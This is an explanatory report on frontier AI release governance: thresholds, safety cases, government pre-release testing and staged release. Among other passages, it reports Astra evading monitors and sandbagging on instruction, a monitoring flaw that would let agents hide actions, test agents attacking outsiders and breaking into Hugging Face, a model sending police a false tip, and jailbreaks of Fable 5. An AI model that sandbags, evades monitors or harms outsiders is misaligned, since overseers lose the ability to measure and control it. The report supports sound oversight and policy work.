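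Poor absolute estimates can still support useful comparisons. A forecaster who is too pessimistic about epidemics will probably be too pessimistic both with and without safeguards, so much of the error cancels when one estimate is divided by the other. The finding that safeguards and DNA screening could remove most of the added risk is therefore more trustworthy than any single probability in the study. Errors don't cancel this way in comparisons between different harms, because errors in forecasting epidemics and estimating fraud have different causes. An analyst can still test a ranking of different harms by recalculating it with the lowest and highest plausible inputs. If the order changes, the developer should report that the ranking is uncertain and explain which assumption the order depends on.

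## Thresholds that decide whether a model may be released

A ranking of risks shows a developer what to work on first, but not whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. Developers make that decision using thresholds, which are levels set in advance at which they must act before continuing. Setting them early helps because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to find its own test results acceptable.

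### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on harm. For example, a developer might decide that no release may add more than 0.01 percentage points to the annual chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers and finds capability thresholds in nine.

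Developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk because they can test capability before release. To apply a risk threshold, they would also have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack and how often safeguards will fail. The forecasters put the annual risk of a major outbreak anywhere from 0.005% to 1%, so they could not have agreed on whether a model had exceeded a limit of 0.1%.

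Capability is an imperfect substitute for risk because equally capable models can pose very different risks. A model that only 50 vetted security teams can use is less dangerous than an equally capable one with 100 million users. The risk also changes after the test, even if the model's capability stays the same. It falls if DNA suppliers start screening orders and rises if someone publishes a jailbreak. Capability thresholds also don't measure propensity, which is how a model tends to behave, so the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) proposes a second trigger based on benchmarks of how safely a model behaves.

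Some thresholds fall between the two types. Google DeepMind's first level for weapons, as METR reproduces it, requires uplift that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". This is close to a risk threshold, but it has no number.

Developers also have to choose between wording that is easy to measure and wording that describes the danger. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets a cyber threshold at a 50% success rate on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview would very probably have crossed it, given its perfect record on UK AISI's longest tasks. OpenAI's "Critical" level instead refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". That is closer to what people fear, but someone has to decide how many systems count as "many".

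### How the EU code decides what is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1 of the EU code, signatories define tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though signatories may add propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a risk outside the four the code specifies, signatories may use other criteria for it.

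The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues set no maximum number of expected deaths or dollars, so two companies could accept very different risks and both follow the code if each can justify its choice to the EU AI Office.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the assessment understated the risk, or the safeguards fail. For example, a higher token limit raised one model's time horizon about sixfold in UK AISI's tests. If a developer set a tier at eight hours and tested only with the lower limit, it would have to act once the measured horizon reached about 80 minutes to allow for an error of that size.

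Under Measure 4.2, signatories may develop, sell or use the model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or recall the model, as necessary, and repeat the assessment. Their report to the AI Office must state the conditions under which their justification would no longer be valid. This is useful because the office then knows what to watch for after release.

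### OpenAI's cyber determinations

OpenAI uses two capability levels: "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" for those that could open new ones. In cyber security, a model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. To reach Critical, it must either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal.

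| Date in 2026 | Finding | What OpenAI had to do or did |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, as a precaution | Secure the model, guard against misuse before release, and guard against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| 7 August | Critical "cannot be ruled out" for GPT-6 Astra | Tighten security, monitor all agentic use, and pause internal work that fell short |
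| 1 September | Astra declared Critical | Show that safeguards were sufficient during development as well as for release |

In February OpenAI applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, which let the company release the model without settling whether it had crossed the High threshold.

The August finding was also provisional. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, and as SiliconANGLE observed, the company did not specify which of the two criteria Astra might meet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring under the safeguards introduced that month used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause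 the activity.

The evidence published in September mostly concerns the first criterion. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. According to OpenAI, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox in 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

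OpenAI treated the browser and operating system as sufficient evidence of a general ability, which was the more cautious reading of the threshold. A company could have argued that the threshold was not met, since two targets are not obviously "many" and the outside testers at Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule for what to do once a model reaches Critical. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at Critical until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, but in September it linked the pause to the attack on Hugging Face, and smaller-scale work continued afterwards. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before declaring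 Astra Critical. In mid-August it was still describing the new framework as future work.

In OpenAI's defence, it had promised to halt only until it had specified the safeguards, and it set stricter requirements during August. But what it published mainly described measures taken for Astra, and an outsider would struggle to use that to check whether the next Critical model is safe enough.

### Anthropic's biological determinations

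Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. To justify release, Anthropic therefore has to show that its safeguards hold against a novice trying to make a known weapon. For novel weapons, it relies on the limits of the model's capabilities.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but that it had not crossed CB-2. This looks contradictory, because CB-2 is mainly about well-resourced attackers and "significantly" sounds like enough help to count.

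The two statements are consistent if the help concerns known weapons. For example, a model could save an expert team six months in producing a known pathogen but not help it design a worse one. The team would have received significant help, and the model would still be below CB-2.

The distinction is less clear in practice. An expert team needs many of the same laboratory skills to make a known agent as a novel one, so a model that helps with known agents will probably help with parts of the work on novel ones. To judge the two risks separately, a developer needs evidence that the model is weak at the steps specific to novel weapons, especially design.

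OpenAI reserves its Critical biological level mainly for novel threats, and it tested Astra on four harmless prediction tasks as substitutes for designing one. Astra scored below the provisional threshold on all four. It came closest in predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. In predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of various mammals, its best version scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set three of the four thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts and admits that choosing them was difficult. A score below a threshold is some evidence that a model cannot design a new pathogen, but nobody has shown that the danger begins at the threshold rather than at a lower score.

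Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. The CBRN-4 level in Anthropic's earlier policy, which METR reproduces, covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Its examples of such help included novel design and "substantially accelerating existing processes". Under that definition, the six months the team saved on a known pathogen might have been enough to cross the threshold. The June judgement on Mythos 5 is therefore much easier to defend under CB-2 than it would have been under CBRN-4.

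### From a crossed threshold to an acceptable residual risk

Developers usually still release a model that crosses a threshold, but they must show that safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. At OpenAI, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each to a safeguard, gives evidence of how well the safeguards work and assesses the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

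Testers measure the safeguards in layers. They send the model a fixed set of hostile requests and count refusals. They also use attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and they test the classifiers that inspect its inputs and outputs. Without classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A refusal rate of 91.5% offers less protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A classifier that caught nine in ten of the attempts that got past the refusals would cut that chance to about 8%. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because an attack that gets past one layer may be more likely than average to get past the next. OpenAI trains its biological refusals separately from its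 classifiers to make these shared failures less likely.

Four outside companies tested Astra's full set of safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI told the companies which layer had blocked an attempt, which ordinary users are not told, so the result is better evidence than it would be without that feedback. But the testing covered a limited period, and OpenAI's own automated searches did find jailbreaks, which it then acted to mitigate.

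Stronger safeguards also block more legitimate work. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the biological requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards could interrupt even tasks unrelated to security.

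OpenAI's standard for release is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this phrase would fit any level of danger and so sets no standard. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, go further and argue that the framework guarantees no mitigation practices at all. The Astra delay shows that OpenAI does sometimes hold work back, but the critics are concerned with what the framework requires, and OpenAI may not hold back next time.

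### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Its author starts with a main claim, such as "this release will not lead to severe cyber harm", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support or refute.

The simplest safety case is that the model is incapable of the harm. Once a model crosses the capability threshold, the developer needs a different argument. For malicious users, OpenAI suggests arguing that attackers cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, a developer might argue that it reliably follows instructions, that oversight will stop it, or that it lacks the permissions to do harm.

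Setting the argument out this way shows its weakest part. A developer that relies on monitoring to catch a rogue agent needs evidence that the monitor can detect an agent that is hiding its intentions, and a low rate of bad behaviour in ordinary tests doesn't show that. OpenAI reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor but is also better at evading monitors. The improved behaviour supports the claim that the model is aligned, but its greater ability to evade monitors weakens the claim that monitoring would catch it if it weren't.

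The EU code requires signatories to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, which is close to requiring a safety case. The public usually sees less detail. OpenAI, for example, published only a summary of Astra's Safeguards Report because the full version contains information that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the full report from the public, but not from a trusted outside reviewer.

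### Who has to prove what

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold. But it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, its score rose to 90%. Counting refusals this way puts the burden on showing that the model is not dangerous. Under this rule, Astra crossed three of the four thresholds for High, and OpenAI applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

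If adding safeguards to a safe model would cost $50 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would do $10 billion of damage, the developer should add them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.5%. If the required response were a halt costing $2 billion, the chance would have to exceed 20%. Developers therefore have a reason to want more proof before declaring a level that requires a halt. This would be justified only if the possible damage were the same as at the level that requires safeguards, but Critical capabilities are supposed to be much more dangerous. If they could do $400 billion of damage, a halt would be worthwhile whenever the chance exceeded 0.5%.

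OpenAI accepted that burden for Astra's cyber abilities and acted as soon as it could not rule out Critical. For biology, it concluded that Astra did not need Critical treatment because the model had not reached the provisional thresholds. Most of the biological scores were well below those thresholds, which partly justifies treating the two areas differently, but the biological tests are less established than the cyber tests.

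Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, makes low scores less reliable. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases. The framework recommends either overcoming sandbagging or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. Assuming an upper bound will matter more as models get better at hiding sandbagging.

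Under the EU code, the developer must find the risks acceptable before it proceeds, so an inconclusive test formally counts against release, although the developer also decides whether the test was inconclusive.

### When a rival lowers its standards

Developers worry that careful companies will fall behind careless ones. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

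The argument for this clause is based on marginal risk. If attackers can already use an equally capable unprotected model, blocking them on a second one achieves little and still inconveniences defenders. Similarly, the EU code does not require developers to protect a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one.

Letting companies weaken their safeguards to match a rival's could start a race to the bottom. Suppose company A stops 95% of misuse and company B stops 50%. If A could drop to B's level, and B could then cite A's lower standard to cut its own to 40%, both would keep falling. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's prevents that cycle, but it would still let A fall to 51% if the other conditions were met. Whether they were met would depend largely on A's own claim that attackers would use B's model anyway.

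In February 2026, Anthropic went further and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In December 2025, METR had counted it among eight developers whose policies included conditions for halting development. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may be no safer.

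Critics can reply that the pledge was most valuable in this situation. A company gives up little by promising to pause only when it is comfortably ahead, and in a close race no company may ever think its lead is large enough. If every developer reasons this way, none will pause, though all might prefer that everyone did. Each company also judges its own lead, and outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

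Anthropic's argument is strongest for a long pause, during which a rival could overtake the company and its influence over the industry would shrink. The argument is weaker for a short pause, since OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest run until late August, and still released Astra on 3 September. The argument also does not explain why a company without a lead should release a model before its safeguards are ready, when the company could delay the launch and continue its research.

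California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that promises to pause and doesn't could face penalties. This risk makes firm promises more credible, but it may also lead companies to make fewer of them.

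## Government testing before release

Developers write their own thresholds and judge whether their models have crossed them. Governments therefore test frontier models too, often before the public can use them. In voluntary testing, a developer gives the government access to a model but remains free to release it whatever the testers find. Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until the government gives permission. The UK, the US and the EU do not license frontier models. But a government review can still delay a release, as happened in the US in June 2026, because few companies want to defy a government that buys their products and can restrict their exports.

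### What testers receive

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model prompts and read its output. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access covers everything, including the parameters and training data.

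The US centre often receives versions of models with reduced or no safeguards. This still counts as black-box access under the classification in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), because the tester sees only the model's output.

Grey-box access is especially useful for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who collects 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If she can read the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, she can calculate the 1-in-10,000 figure directly, though only for answers she thinks to check. White-box access also lets testers alter the model's internal states, which can expose abilities the model doesn't show when questioned and could help them detect sandbagging.

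Testers also need documents, such as the developer's full test reports, which let them check whether a low score came from poor elicitation. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that combine access to the model with access to information.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
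| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as test methods and how well filters perform | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in practical terms, which the three levels are meant to do. The reasoning in the last row implies that a government that decides whether a model may be released should have white-box access. Outside testers often get only black-box access.

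Developers have a legitimate reason to limit what testers can access. A tester who can read word probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's size and design, and a leaked report on weak filters would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks, for example by having testers work on site or through an interface that keeps the parameters on the company's servers.

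### How long testers have

The EU code treats at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most model evaluations, but published test periods are usually shorter. The examples below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model researched and a person spot-checked.

| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
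| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Developers often don't disclose the test period, so these examples may not be typical. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour, also had early access to Opus 4.6. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop.

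A clean result is much less informative when the test is short. Suppose a flaw in a model's safeguards takes an average of ten person-days to find, and is equally likely to turn up on any day of searching. Two testers have a 45% chance of finding it in three days and a 98% chance in 20. If they initially thought there was a 50% chance that such a flaw existed, finding nothing should lower their estimate to only 35% after three days, but to about 2% after 20.

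Longer tests can delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during those 20 days, so that the version it releases differs from the one the testers examined.

### How the UK lost and regained access

UK AISI published its first test results in May 2024. It had tested five publicly available models and found all of them highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Later that year, the UK and US institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had assessed 30 models.

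UK AISI's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the developer, warn ministers and publish its findings, but it can't stop the release.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting UK AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. UK AISI's director wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the model.

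Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, which would fit the policy if US officials had already finished testing it.

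On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. NDTV Profit calls this a reversal of the US policy. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

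The announcement did not give the UK a right to this access. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but that wouldn't help if the US government forbade the developer to hand the model over.

### The American order of June 2026

In May 2026 the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

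President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a separate process for cyber capabilities. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director then decides which models qualify, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

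The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days for the model. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, and it sets no penalty for declining to take part. But Levi and colleagues point out that a company that declines may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner itself.

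Keeping the benchmark secret stops its questions from leaking into training data. It also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold makes sense, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that officials could widen or narrow the review without telling anyone.

The White House finalised the framework for these tests in early August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes them as voluntary assessments of offensive cyber ability. The White House did not disclose how it would score models or when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

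### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Two releases in June showed how much pressure the government could apply without a licensing law. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, a government directive barred non-US citizens from using it or Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were US citizens, so it suspended access for everyone.

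Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. Anthropic then worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

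Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. That sounds like licensing, which the June order says it does not authorise. But the order left the government's existing powers in place, and ITPro describes the June measures as export restrictions.

On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and delayed the wider release at the government's request. The first customers needed government approval, according to Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

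The suspension of Fable 5 gave Anthropic time to strengthen a safeguard that had failed. But it also took the model away from people using it for defence, and if Anthropic was right that other public models offered the same help, it removed little risk while it lasted. A common standard for grading jailbreaks would have made this easier to judge. The case also shows why testing before release is not enough, since the jailbreak became known only after the model was public.

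### A small centre close to the White House

The US centre, now called CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to an Associated Press report carried by América TeVé. In April the government removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Tom's Hardware reports that White House officials were concerned about his ties to his former employer, Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor left after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting director since.

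In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked staff to report to it informally. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the request threatens this independence and that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

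The Associated Press described no case of an altered finding, but outsiders have little chance of noticing one if the centre doesn't publish its findings. The administration's dispute with Anthropic also raises the worry that a government could use a safety review to punish a company it dislikes. However, two weeks after the Fable 5 directive, the government also held back GPT-5.6, reportedly over similar cyber concerns, which makes a grudge against Anthropic a less convincing explanation for the directive.

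### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November that would make testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and again after substantial changes, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would check whether the models could help with serious cyber threats or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The June order covers only cyber capabilities.

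The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could take 30 more. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, which makes the scheme close to licensing. The main difference from licensing is that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

This prevents officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it makes the scheme depend heavily on staffing. Suppose the NSA could review two models at a time and each review took 60 days. It would finish about 12 reviews a year. If five developers each submitted a new or substantially changed model every two months, the agency would receive 30 a year, and developers could release about 18 of them without a completed review.

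As of 17 November, the bill was with two House committees. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January.

### What the EU can do

The EU has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

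Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, compared with the $1 million maximum for a first violation in New York.

A developer does not need the office's approval to launch a model. Signatories to the EU code normally submit their risk report by the time they put the model on the market, so the office may start reading it after people have begun using the model. A recall order would also do little once people have copied an open-weight model. There appears to be no public record yet of the office ordering a developer to restrict or recall a frontier model.

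### Private assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI is also letting private organisations examine its work from the inside. METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, each sent one researcher for a pilot between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. The public received only a broad summary of the findings, which OpenAI received in a 61-page report.

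In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful actions.

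Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

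Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also approves individual members of some of the teams. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. But Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, which could prevent Apollo from reporting problems that only an insider would mention. thezvi points out that the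 four assessments also don't cover whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises.

### Expertise and independence

Private testers can't replace government testers where the relevant knowledge is secret. A tester may need classified designs to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is correct. Gottheimer says private testers lack the necessary capacity and security clearances.

Government teams can also find flaws that companies miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that the US centre discovered in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The centre's experts could take control of that computer about half the time by combining the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the agent. They found the vulnerabilities after the product's release, although they had also had early access.

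These advantages depend on staff and money. An underfunded institute is likely to run fewer tests and supervise them less closely. UK AISI is much better funded than the American centre, yet its agents still attacked outsiders during a test in July. The funding gap is relatively easy to close, since matching the UK's budget would cost the US about $70 million more a year.

Political influence is harder to remove, because the agencies that hold classified knowledge answer to the same government that might want a particular result. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on trust in institutions, without evidence that people can verify. The same objection applies to a secret government test. To reduce political influence, a government could keep the questions classified but publish what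 the test covers, how long it lasted, what access the testers had and whether the model crossed the threshold. Congress or a court could then ask why officials had delayed one company's model and cleared another's with the same result.

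## Staged, restricted, delayed and withheld release

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a model can limit who has access to the model, turn off certain functions, or delay release until its safeguards are better. People now use "staged release" for several of these choices. *Staged release*, a forum post about the practice, observes that the term has become vaguer since 2019, when OpenAI used it for the gradual publication of GPT-2, an early language model.

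### Who gets access, to which functions, and when

Four kinds of release differ in their answers to these questions:

- In a staged release, the developer opens the model to successive, larger groups, or opens more of its functions, and makes a decision between stages.
- In a restricted release, only vetted users get the model or its most dangerous functions, and the developer doesn't promise wider access.
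- In a delayed release, outsiders get the model later than the developer had planned.
- A withheld model stays inside the company, with no date for release.

"Release" here means access for people outside the company. None of the four kinds of release limits the risk from a company's own research and tests, such as the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

A model can move from one category to another. A withheld model becomes a delayed one if the developer eventually launches it, and a restricted release becomes the first stage of a staged release if the public gets access later. The label therefore has to depend on what the developer has committed to at the time.

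Delays are particularly hard to identify from outside. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that OpenAI paused activities related to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because of its cyber abilities. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI announced the pause. Unless a company has already announced a launch date, outsiders can't tell how much of such a gap is delay and how much is preparation it would have done anyway.

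A company can release most of a model's functions to everyone and withhold a few. *Staged release* suggests initially withholding powerful scaffolding and fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own data. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service.

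### What turns a schedule into a stage

A staged release needs a condition for admitting more users. A plan to admit 1,000 users on Monday and everyone else on Friday is only a schedule if nothing that happens in between could stop it. A usable condition specifies the evidence the developer will collect, the result that would stop the expansion, and the person or body that decides. For example, a company might pay 50 skilled attackers to work on a model for three weeks and promise not to admit more users until it has fixed any jailbreak that produces a working exploit.

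Hired attackers are useful because a small early group of ordinary users may not include anyone who would use the model for a serious crime. A vetted group is even less likely to include such a person, since the developer chose its members for being unlikely to misuse the model. Early users are much better at finding faults that affect everyone, such as a filter that blocks harmless work.

A stage can also be too short. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police that nobody noticed for 72 days, so a one-week stage would have ended long before anyone could learn from the mistake.

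The condition for widening access also determines who bears the burden of proof. If access widens on a fixed date unless someone objects, the objector needs evidence of danger. Toh and Jain would put the burden on the developer. They propose that an outside body sort models into tiers by capability, autonomy, field of use and proven safety, and that a model not yet shown to be safe get the narrowest access its tier allows. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) similarly argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should publish open-weight models only with credible evidence that the risks can be controlled. Neither proposal gives a number for how much evidence is enough.

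The EU code includes staged access in its examples of safety mitigations. Samwald and colleagues describe three ways to do it:

- limit an API (a connection through which software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers) to vetted users;
- expand access gradually on the basis of monitoring after release;
- keep the parameters private at first.

Only gradual expansion based on monitoring gives a developer a reason to continue or stop a release. Vetting users restricts who gets access, and a company could keep a model's parameters private for a few months because it wants to sell access first.

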